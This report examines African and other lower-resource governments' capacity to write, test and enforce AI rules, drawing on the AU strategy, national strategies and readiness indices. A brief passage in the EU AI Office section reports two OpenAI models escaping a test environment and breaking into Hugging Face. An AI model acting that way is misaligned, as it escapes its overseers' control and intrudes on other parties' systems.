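# State capacity for AI oversight in African and other lower-resource governments

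## What does a government need in order to oversee AI?

A government oversees artificial intelligence (AI) by writing rules for it, evaluating AI systems, and enforcing the rules against the companies that build or use them. Many governments that employ few engineers, in Africa and elsewhere, have begun this work in recent years, and most of the products they hope to regulate come from companies abroad. Their progress depends on what political scientists call state capacity.

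State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it more strictly as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. If two countries pass the same law against biased lending, but only one country's lenders change their behaviour because of it, that country's government has more capacity in that field. Nobody can observe a causal link directly, so Lindvall and Teorell look at the resources that strengthen it, chiefly revenue, a trained workforce and information. Overseeing companies also requires legal authority, because an inspector with no right to demand a document will usually not get it.

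Outcomes alone are a bad measure of a government's capacity to oversee AI. A country where few firms use AI will record few injustices involving AI, whether or not it has a competent regulator. Intention also matters. If a government passes an AI law to please donors and never means to apply it, its failure to apply the law doesn't show that it lacks capacity. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is unwilling or unable to enforce its laws. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, attribute the lack of enforcement to structure rather than political will. Both are former civil servants in Bangladesh, and they write that new regulatory bodies there begin with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries. They expect the country's planned National Data Governance Authority to open with about a dozen such officials,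 most of them with no background in machine learning.

### Who counts as a lower-resource government

A lower-resource government has little money or few specialists for the task at hand, so the term covers some richer states as well as low-income ones. South Africa and Mauritius are middle-income states whose banks and universities employ capable data scientists, yet their governments have few AI specialists. Pay is a large part of the reason across the continent. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Chimboza and Waita, 2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper, finds that African public-sector jobs often lack the salaries and career prospects to attract and keep skilled people, especially in IT and data management. A richer economy can make this worse because it gives those people more jobs to choose from outside government.

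National income also hides differences in capacity within a single state. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, notes that a national average would miss the "islands of excellence" in Brazil's bureaucracy. He also notes that central banks across the developing world run far better than they did before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because they hire more professional staff. A government may therefore have few resources for testing AI models but be quite well equipped to supervise banks.

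### The three tasks

Writing rules, evaluating AI systems and enforcing the rules require different people and different powers, and a government can be good at one and bad at another.

| Task | Staff skills | Money | Legal powers | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Legal drafters, people who know the sector, someone who understands how AI systems fail | Salaries, consultations, background studies | A mandate to regulate the sector | Which firms use AI, for what, and who supplies it |
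| Evaluating systems | Machine-learning specialists, statisticians, speakers of the users' languages | Competitive pay, test data, computing time | A right to demand access and run tests | The model or an interface to it, the user's settings, records of past decisions |
| Enforcing | Investigators, lawyers, case managers, a technical witness | Long cases and appeals | Powers to order documents and changes, to fine, and to suspend; some hold over foreign firms | Complaints, company logs, whistleblowers |

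An invented case shows how the rows connect. A lender in an African country offers small loans by phone. An applicant types a few lines about her business, and the lender adds her mobile-money history and sends everything to a general-purpose AI model run by a company abroad. The model returns "approve" or "refuse" with a sentence of explanation, and the lender follows it. After some months, traders who write in a regional language notice that the lender refuses them far more often than it refuses neighbours who write in English. One of them complains to the ministry for digital affairs, which employs lawyers and an IT department but no machine-learning specialist.

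### Writing the rules

The ministry may already have an AI strategy, a government plan that sets goals for AI but usually binds nobody. The trader cannot rely on a strategy in court. She needs binding rules, which are laws and regulations that authorities can enforce through penalties or the courts. Her country may have some of these even without an AI law. Many states have a personal data law and a public data protection authority to enforce it. That authority could investigate whether the lender had the right to send her records abroad, though it may lack the power to assess whether the model evaluates borrowers well.

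If the ministry drafts an AI law, it will probably start from the EU AI Act, which many other governments use as a template. The Act is risk-based, meaning it puts heavier duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans nine practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most everyday systems almost alone. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, the level just below the bans. A ministry that copies the EU's list therefore doesn't have to work out how to classify its lender's credit scoring.

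The duties are harder to copy. Suppose the draft requires lenders to give every refused applicant a reason. The lender in the example already does this, because its model produces a sentence such as "insufficient income history" with each refusal. But that sentence is also generated text and may not match what drove the decision. The same application in English, with the same income history, might have been approved. The European Commission concedes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. A drafter with no technical colleague is likely to accept the model's sentence as compliance.

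An accuracy requirement can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants would repay a loan, and the law requires a lending model to be right 90 percent of the time. A lender could refuse every speaker of a language that 3 percent of applicants use, approve everyone else, and still be right in about 92 percent of cases. A specialist would quickly see this and ask for error rates for each group. She would also require lenders to keep each application, the instructions given to the model and the exact version used, and give the regulator the right to run the applications again. Without that clause, whoever has to test the system later will not have the material to do so.

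### Evaluating the system

Evaluation means structured testing of an AI system for performance, bias or dangerous behaviour. A reasonable test of the lender's system is to put 500 past applications into both languages, with nothing else changed, and submit both versions. The system might give the same answer to both versions in 428 pairs, refuse only the regional-language version in 60, and refuse only the English version in 12. If language made no difference, the 72 mismatches would split about 36 each way. A split as lopsided as 60 to 12 would happen by chance less than once in a million tries.

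The ministry can afford the computing for this test, since a thousand queries to a commercial model cost little. But it has to know which test to run, and it needs the instructions the lender gave the model. It also needs the version of the model the lender was using at the time of the complaint, which the foreign company may have since replaced. Finally, it must settle with the data protection authority whether it may send applicants' records abroad again.

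The lender then replies that people who apply in the regional language default more often, so the model has merely picked up a real difference in risk. To check this, the ministry needs repayment records, which exist only for people who got loans and not for the traders the lender refused. The ministry could make the lender approve a random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse for some months, and track whether they repay. That requires the legal power to order the trial and somebody who can design it. Without such a person, the ministry is likely to accept the lender's default figures unchecked or drop the matter.

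None of this requires the ministry to evaluate the underlying model in general. If the lender's supplier sells a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, finding out whether it could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon is a separate and much larger job that needs different specialists and much deeper access. A government without the capacity for that can still do the ministry's smaller job if it can hire or borrow one or two good people. Even that is slow, and Lindvall and Teorell's account suggests this is because states have to build up skilled staff over years and cannot produce them with a sudden grant.

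### Enforcing

The lender has an office, a licence and a local bank account, which makes it much easier to reach than its supplier. Whether it obeys is partly a matter of arithmetic. Lindvall and Teorell describe coercion with a simple inequality, in which *y* is what the state wants, ~*y* is the alternative and *u* is the value of each to the person or firm in question:

u(y) > u(~y) − u(punishment)

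A firm complies with a rule when complying is worth more to it than breaking the rule and risking punishment. A thinly staffed regulator can't be sure of punishing a breach, so the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and collects. If a lender saves $200,000 a year by skipping the required tests and the annual fine is $1 million, it gains by breaking the law whenever that chance is below one in five. Parliament can raise the fine with a vote, but the regulator needs investigators to raise the chance of collecting it.

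The ministry gets stuck again when it has to prove who is at fault. The lender will blame the foreign company's model, and the company will answer that the lender wrote the instructions and chose to follow the output without review. Both may be partly right. To find out, someone has to read the logs and rerun the applications under different instructions. The ministry can hire an outside expert to do this if it knows what to ask for and can judge the answer.

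Any fine may end up in court, so oversight also depends on the capacity of judges. Chimboza and Waita report that Kenya's judiciary receives less than half of the resources it needs and runs at 45 percent of its optimum capacity. An agency that already licenses lenders, typically the central bank, may achieve more than a new AI regulator because it can threaten to withdraw their licences. But this gives it power only over the lender, and the company that runs the model may have no staff or assets in the country.

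### The EU's AI Office as a yardstick

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act at EU level, gives some idea of how many people a serious attempt at oversight takes. In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Older accounts give a total of 125. Lower figures, such as the 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), count only the evaluation unit.

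The European Commission's AI Office is still growing. In July, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, and the Commission's hiring call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), advertised about 40 enforcement posts over 2027, if the budget allows. These are probably the same posts, and filling them would bring the total to around 180.

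The hiring call shows which skills oversight requires. It asks for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and divides the technologists into ten kinds, including auditors, forecasters and specialists in securing model weights (the files that hold a trained model). Even the EU has trouble recruiting these people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. It reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities and hardly more than one employee for each.

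Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's global turnover. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. However, these powers do not guarantee that the office hears about incidents. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. Uuk (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation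 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, adds that the breach fell into a grey area because the Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before release.

The AI Office would not handle the phone lender's case. The office supervises general-purpose models and banned practices, while enforcement against high-risk uses such as credit scoring depends largely on the authorities of the 27 member states. Gao reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Gao also reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would act as their contact point, although they were due to do so by the previous August.

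## What have the African Union and African governments adopted?

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has adopted a continental AI strategy, but Africa has no counterpart to the EU AI Act. Just under a third of AU members have their own strategies. These documents set out what governments hope to gain from AI and, more briefly, how they plan to control it.

### The continental strategy

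Ministers from the member states adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. African communications ministers had asked in 2019 for a working group on a common African position on AI. Yilma and Wodajo (2025) report in *Strategy as Governance* that the group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021, and that little news of it followed. Work sped up in 2024, when the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, held online consultations in April and finished the text by July.

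The summary divides the strategy into five focus areas: using AI for development, limiting its risks, building capabilities such as data, computing and skills, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. The main text adds a sixth, governance and regulation. The strategy lists fifteen action areas under these, most of which concern spreading AI through public services, farming, health, schools and start-ups. Perhaps three deal directly with oversight, covering regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security.

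In its chapter on governance, the AU advises member states to start with existing laws, such as those on personal data and consumer protection, and then look for gaps. It wants them to set up independent institutions to oversee AI, enforce standards and offer redress. It also recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use, the groups they affect, past incidents and how to complain. If such a register covered private lenders, a trader denied a loan by an AI model could learn from it that a model was involved and where to complain.

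The strategy also gives the AU its own tasks, including developing model legislation, setting up an advisory board, and holding a yearly conference on AI safety and security. The most ambitious is to create a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. This resembles a licensing scheme for powerful models, but the companies that train the most powerful models are outside Africa, and nothing in the strategy would require them to apply.

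The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In Phase I, the preparation phase in 2025 and 2026, the AU expected member states to write national strategies, create governance frameworks, raise money and train staff. The AU itself would set up the advisory board and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only with Phase II in 2028. The passage on resources doesn't include any funding figures.

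### Why it binds no state

The AU's continental AI strategy, like most AI strategies, has no legal force. The AU leaves member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility in domesticating" the strategy, chiefly by writing and carrying out their own national strategies.

Yilma and Wodajo point out that the AU uses the word "domesticate" loosely. Domesticating a treaty normally means passing laws that give it effect. The AU seems to mean writing a national strategy, although other passages call for amended statutes and new oversight bodies. So a government can publish its own strategy, change no law, and reasonably say that it has done what the AU asked.

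Binding rules would have required a treaty, and the AU's record with digital treaties is discouraging. It adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but member states were so slow to ratify it that it entered into force only in June 2023. The EU AI Act did not need ratification by member states because an EU regulation applies directly in all of them.

### What Phase I delivered

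Phase I ends in December 2026. Its most visible result is the growth in national AI strategies. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. *AI governance in Africa*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, lists 17 countries that had adopted strategies as of April 2026. It dates five of these adoptions to 2025, the first year of Phase I.

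It is hard to tell how much of this the AU caused. Applying Lindvall and Teorell's test for state capacity means establishing whether governments acted because of the continental strategy. Kenya and Nigeria adopted their own strategies in 2025, but the AU had already named both in 2024 among ten countries that had taken significant steps towards an AI policy. Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho and Libya were not among the ten, so AU influence is more likely in their cases, though they may have had other reasons to act.

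The AU has been slower with its own tasks. It promised an African AI readiness index to measure how prepared each country appears to be to use or govern AI. The index was still only a plan in May 2026, according to *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Its design is also flawed, because the AU intends it to track each state's progress in the priority areas of its national strategy, and most states have no strategy.

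The advisory board and the centres of excellence were due by the end of 2026. The OECD does not mention either in its database entry or case study, but this is weak evidence of delay because the OECD did not write those texts to track the AU's own bodies.

In its 2026 case study, the OECD still describes the African Charter on Trustworthy AI as something for the AU to develop. The OECD attributes the call for the charter to the continental strategy, but the closest the strategy's text comes is a plan for ethics guidelines suited to Africa. The charter began to take shape four months after the strategy, at a meeting that the OECD and the AU held in Cairo in November 2024. Participants in a workshop there started from 17 principles that the researcher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa had distilled from more than 200 existing documents. They discussed which principles fitted African conditions and what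 was missing, and gave priority to diversity, inclusion, human capacity and accountability. AU delegates planned to use the results as a first step towards a draft.

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, released an AI roadmap in February 2025, which Yilma and Wodajo say offers only high-level recommendations on governance. In April 2025 almost every AU member state signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali. Its preamble, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites the continental strategy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, the signatories promised to support national policies that align with the strategy, proposed a platform for sharing policy tools, and endorsed an African scientific panel on AI. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the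 panel, because UN members had already agreed to create an international one with a similar role. East African ministers had a draft regional strategy before them in November 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*.

### The national strategies

Mauritius published the first African AI strategy in 2018 and planned to update it in 2026. The OECD's list shows that African governments published strategies more often after 2022.

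| Year of adoption (OECD) | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Mauritius |
| 2020 | Egypt (updated 2025) |
| 2022 | Rwanda, Tunisia |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe (listed again under 2026) |
| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho (also listed as still developing a strategy), Libya, Nigeria |

The OECD's table has 18 entries for adopted strategies but only 17 countries, because Zimbabwe appears twice. Lesotho appears both as an adopter and among the countries still working on a strategy, so a cautious count is 16. At least 38 of the AU's 55 members therefore had no adopted strategy in April. South Africa, home to many of the continent's AI researchers and firms, had a policy framework from 2024 but no strategy. Togo and Uganda were still writing theirs.

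Some dates in the table are uncertain. The AU dates Algeria's strategy to 2021, while the OECD dates it to 2024. Their dates also differ for Egypt (2021 in the AU's list, 2020 in the OECD's) and Rwanda (2023 and 2022). A government may draft, approve and publish a strategy in different years and then revise it. Algeria was already reviewing its strategy when the AU wrote its list, which may explain the OECD's later date.

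Two developments in November 2026 do not change the count. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide the country's 2026–2030 AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). In Gabon, officials and development partners reviewed a draft AI strategy for the same years (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

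The strategies have different aims. Rwanda wants to become Africa's "AI lab". Algeria plans a centre of excellence for training and research, and Egypt prioritises start-ups and software that processes human language. Mauritius's strategy covers smart ports and maritime traffic. Few governments have followed up with legislation, although Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u note in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws.

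Some governments have also created AI institutes. Yilma and Wodajo list the legal duties of Ethiopia's institute: it leads research, develops and markets AI products, drafts policy and legislation, helps the police with crimes that involve AI, and regulates private AI research and development. A country with few AI experts has good reason to bring them together in one institute, but this means the institute regulates firms whose products may compete with its own.

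### What the strategies stress

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to measure how much African governments care about AI's benefits and about its dangers. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. They judged the collection too small and too mixed for computer methods that sort texts by topic, so they read every document in full and rated it by hand.

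The strategy ratings covered tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and risk, and depth of detail on institutions. All thirteen countries scored high on development. Their safety scores ranged from low to high, and six countries scored low.

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
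| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin | Low | Not rated |
| Egypt | Low | Not rated |
| Mauritania | Low | Not rated |
| Senegal | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Nine countries have scores for both their strategies and their public statements. Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia score lower on their statements than on their strategies, and only South Africa scores higher. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its strategy has a medium-high score, while Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to use aspirational language that may go beyond what a government can carry out. Politicians' speeches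 may be a better guide than strategies to what they will spend money on.

Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish proximate risks from structural risks. Proximate risks are near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased decisions and surveillance. Structural risks are slower and larger: a few companies or states gaining great power through AI, people losing the ability to oversee advanced systems, or such systems pursuing goals that harm people. When the African documents discuss danger at all, they almost always discuss proximate risks. Kenya and Morocco are partial exceptions. Kenya's strategy covers the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data for the benefit of foreigners. Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African government.

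Iluobe and Selvan accept part of the argument that a government with little money may reasonably put electricity and clinics before the risks of advanced AI, but they reply that many of the harms are already occurring. They cite the altered audio clips that circulated during Kenya's 2022 elections and attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Their second explanation is more about capacity. An ordinary regulator can act on a deepfake because it has a visible victim and fits existing laws. Concentration of power has no single victim and no obvious remedy in national law, so even a worried ministry may not know what to put in its strategy.

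The scores deserve caution because they draw on 35 statements from eleven bodies, about three each. Iluobe and Selvan chose only occasions on which AI was the main subject, and they left out some material because of its language. The scores rest on their own judgement, and they report no check in which two people rate the same document separately and compare results. They also don't define the difference between a medium and a medium-high score. They give Nigeria's strategy the top score for safety, but their discussion places the country in an intermediate group. Nearly everyone scores the same on development and institutional detail, so those two scales are of little use for comparing countries.

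The finding that few documents discuss concentrated power or loss of control is more reliable than the scores, because it depends mostly on whether a document mentions the subject. But Iluobe and Selvan overstate it when they conclude that structural risks seem to get no attention. Their own account of Kenya contradicts that, and the AU strategy asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "existential risks of AI". However, that is a single phrase in a long document, and the AU's explanation of safe and secure AI is mainly about keeping out intruders and preventing data breaches.

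The study also does not show that African governments neglect safety more than others do, because it has no comparison group. The AU notes in its strategy that 67 countries worldwide wrote AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, largely focused on competitiveness, research and skills. The African emphasis on development may be typical of national AI strategies.

### Whose ideas the continental strategy contains

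Yilma and Wodajo accuse the AU of failing to work out an African approach to governing AI. In the months before the Accra meeting, UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, told ministers in Accra that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the African position in those talks. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU wrote the strategy mainly for UN negotiators and rushed it through in a few months, with too little time to consult 55 countries or settle what they had in common.

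They find the borrowing clearest in the passage on regulation, where the AU advises African governments to consider best practice abroad and gives the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act, and a British AI regulation as examples. Canada had not enacted its law, and Britain had no such regulation. The strategy also cites a British government paper as the source for its list of digital, political and physical threats from generative AI. Some of its drafters attended a meeting with the OECD in March 2024, held partly to inform the strategy.

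Yilma and Wodajo fear that governments without a clear African model will copy European law, as they have before. Before the Malabo Convention had enough ratifications to take effect, member states modelled their data protection and cybercrime laws on European ones. Ethiopia's draft AI law already resembles the EU's in its risk categories and outright bans.

Other scholars view the strategy more favourably. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats its diplomatic purpose as a strength because, in her view, it shows how African states can agree on priorities and coordinate their positions before international talks reach their final stages. She also reads it as one part of an African approach, alongside the Malabo Convention and the AU's data policy framework. Some contributors to the group of papers that Yilma and Wodajo's article introduces also see merit in the strategy.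 Nanjala Nyabola finds that its ethical demands point in the right direction. George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl, who studied six North African countries, find that the national documents there lean towards European and North American models, while the continental strategy appears more centred on Africa.

The strategy's text gives its defenders some support. Its first guiding principle is "Local First", and it contains proposals on African languages, indigenous knowledge and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that values the community over the individual. Starting with a strategy is also normal. The EU published its AI strategy in 2018, six years before it adopted the AI Act. Yilma and Wodajo acknowledge the parallel but see no clear path from the AU's strategy to a treaty or other common rules.

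The criticism is stronger on regulation than on the strategy as a whole. Spiniello's defence does not really answer it, because a text can help diplomats agree on a position and still be of little use to a regulator. The diplomatic gains are also uncertain. Yilma and Wodajo observe that the compact's main results on AI were a scientific panel and a global dialogue, which left little room for distinctively African values. After the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, Spiniello herself wrote that the usual vocabulary of digital power did not fully reflect the range of participants' perspectives. An official drafting a national law will find advice in the strategy to study the EU AI Act, but no guidance on which of the Act's duties a ministry with few engineers could enforce.

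## How large is the capacity gap, and how well is it measured?

African governments score well below the world average on AI readiness indices, which several organisations have built to measure how well governments could oversee AI, or something close to it. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a gap in state capacity, because the scores depend heavily on published documents, infrastructure and research, and very little on what regulators do. Counting governments' AI strategies does not show how well they could oversee AI either.

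### How the main indices work

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion of AI, and resilience to AI's risks. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public.

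Sub-Saharan Africa averages 29.12 out of 100 in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, the lowest of nine regions. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) gives a world average of 41.40, but that figure is approximate because it comes from a December 2025 release containing wrong scores, which Oxford Insights corrected in January. Two other figures from the faulty release still circulate: an average of 28.04 for Sub-Saharan Africa, which appears in Channels TV's *Nigeria's AI Journey Gains Momentum, Hits Global Top 35 for Policy* (2026), and a rank of 72nd for Nigeria, which is 70th in the corrected edition.

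The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a South African think tank called the Global Center on AI Governance, is narrower and pays more attention to human rights. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes the second edition, published in July 2026. The center turned international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, into indicators and hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence. The experts recorded whether the country had a law, policy or guideline on each topic and whether the government had acted on it, for example by setting up an oversight body or a monitoring system. They also looked at the work of civil society and at wider conditions in the country. The evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025, so the index leaves out anything governments did after that.

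Africa averages 21.79 out of 100 on this index, compared with about 35 worldwide, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Of the 39 African countries covered, only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco score above the world average. Canadian and British public money pays for most of the index. The Global Center on AI Governance has also worked on other projects with Google and Meta, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), and both companies have an interest in the rules the index scores.

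*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) at research institutes in Beijing, scores only 40 countries, on 43 indicators. High-income countries average 58 on "governance instruments", which cover strategies, legislation and participation in international initiatives, while middle-income countries average 38. On "governance effectiveness", high-income countries average 43 and middle-income countries average 46.

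The AGILE Index shows a 20-point gap in making rules but does not measure whether middle-income governments apply their rules as well as rich ones do. The findings that Zeng and colleagues report under effectiveness cover public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, the openness of models and datasets, and the number of papers on AI governance, but not enforcement. The 20-point gap probably understates how far behind the poorest states are, because the sample contains no low-income countries.

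The table sorts the contents of the three indices only roughly. For instance, the governance pillar of the Oxford index also covers structures inside government.

| Index | Documents and commitments | Working institutions | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Policy capacity; governance; part of resilience | Public sector adoption | AI infrastructure; development and diffusion |
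| Global Index on Responsible AI | A law, policy or guideline on each topic | Evidence that the government has acted on it | Civil society activity; wider conditions |
| AGILE Index | Strategies, laws, membership of international initiatives | None | Research output, public trust, open models, recorded AI incidents |

### Nigeria's two rankings

Nigeria ranks 38th in the world on the Global Index on Responsible AI and 70th on the Oxford index. Its Global Index score of 45.93 is higher than Singapore's (45.21) and China's (43.58). The Global Index mainly measures how many human-rights topics a government's rules and policies cover, so these scores don't show that Nigeria is better able than Singapore to inspect an AI system. South Africa leads Sub-Saharan Africa on the Oxford index but is below the world average on the Global Index.

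Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reports that the index's researchers praised Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which promises AI literacy and teacher training, and its Data Protection Act of 2023, which prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing. They also praised a 2025 directive that adds safeguards for children's data, and a government programme that trains young people in technical skills. Only the training programme is an activity rather than a document. The rule on automated decisions is still valuable, because it is the kind of rule that a trader refused a loan by an AI model could invoke, but it would help her only if the data protection authority applied it to lenders.

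Nigeria ranked 80th in the first edition, in 2024, with a score of about 7, according to ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria Tops Africa in Responsible AI Governance, Strengthening Digital Economy Ambitions* (2026). Its score has risen more than sixfold in two years, but its state capacity can hardly have grown that fast. In those two years, Nigeria published a strategy and a directive, and the center changed its method to separate rules from their implementation. Scores in the first edition were also generally low. For example, Georgia ranked 60th of 138 countries with 17.83 points, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*.

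The Oxford index makes it possible to see where a government's points come from.

| Pillar (score out of 100) | Nigeria | Uganda | South Africa | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 80.50 | 12.00 | 43.00 | 77.50 |
| Governance | 78.13 | 45.75 | 76.58 | 90.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 39.10 | 33.92 | 60.05 | 76.27 |
| Public sector adoption | 47.46 | 70.84 | 64.93 | 97.18 |
| Development and diffusion | 39.45 | 20.91 | 37.28 | 68.20 |
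| Resilience | 42.66 | 33.65 | 40.81 | 88.63 |

Nigeria scores higher than France on policy capacity, which here means a clear national vision for AI, resources committed to it and international cooperation. This differs from state capacity. Uganda has almost the reverse profile. It was still writing its strategy in April 2026 and scores 12 on policy capacity, but it is far ahead of Nigeria on public sector adoption, the pillar that covers the delivery of digital services. Uganda's adoption score fits what is known of its administration. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026) describes a Ugandan AI assistant that answers staff questions from inside the government's document system. Running such a tool requires a functioning IT department, which writing a strategy does not, though it is a different task from auditing a private company's model.

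Membership of international bodies also counts towards a country's score. Kenya ranks 18th worldwide on the resilience pillar, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. It is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that test advanced AI models. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's good resilience result partly to the membership of Australia and New Zealand.

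### Many new frameworks, few binding ones

Governments in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer regions, have been adding to their AI policies quickly. Between the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of topics their frameworks cover rose 88 percent, from 2.5 to 4.7. In the Global North it rose 35 percent, from 8.2 to 11.1. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* gives 83 percent for the Global South, but the center behind the index gives 88 percent, which fits the averages.

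The gap between the North and the South grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, as the North added 2.9 topics and the South 2.2. The South's percentage growth was higher because it started from a much lower base.

The center also classifies 78 percent of the South's frameworks as non-binding, compared with 42 percent of the North's. If those shares apply across all the topics, the average government in the South has binding rules on about one topic and the average government in the North on about six.

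The proportions are even lower in Africa. Le360 reports that 79.5 percent of the African indicators have no framework and only 4.68 percent have a fully binding one. The center counts 170 African cases where a framework covers a topic, of which 21 percent are legally enforceable. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, with about a fifth of the possible cases having some framework and about a fifth of those frameworks being binding.

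The implementation part of this index comes closest to measuring state capacity. Where a framework existed, the center's experts found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. African governments had acted on 65.52 percent of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20.45 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. This difference is plausible because a ministry can implement a skills policy by running courses, whereas an ethics policy needs people who can examine AI systems.

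Le360 reports that the center attributes the disparities between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than to political ambition. This can't be confirmed from the index, because its experts recorded whether a government had acted but not why it hadn't. Courses are also more popular with voters and companies than inspections, so a government with plenty of specialists might show the same pattern.

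The weakest area worldwide is governments' own use of AI in public services. Only 18 percent of the 135 countries require disclosure of the AI systems their governments use. The African Union's continental strategy recommends public registers, which would meet that need and take less technical skill than almost any other measure in the index.

### Small states

The Oxford index is unusually useful here because it covers very small countries, which most comparisons of AI governance leave out. The Pacific region averages 31.05, slightly above Sub-Saharan Africa, but that average includes Australia (73.11) and New Zealand (61.23). The remaining dozen or so island states average about 25. Fiji ranks highest of these, at 108th, and plans a national AI strategy for 2027. The others all rank below 130th. Tonga and the Solomon Islands address AI within broader digital strategies.

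Eighteen countries score zero on policy capacity. Four are Pacific states (Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu) and eight are African, among them Madagascar, Niger and Sudan. A zero means that Oxford Insights found no sign of a national AI policy. It doesn't show whether an existing regulator, such as a central bank, could deal with an AI system used by the country's lenders.

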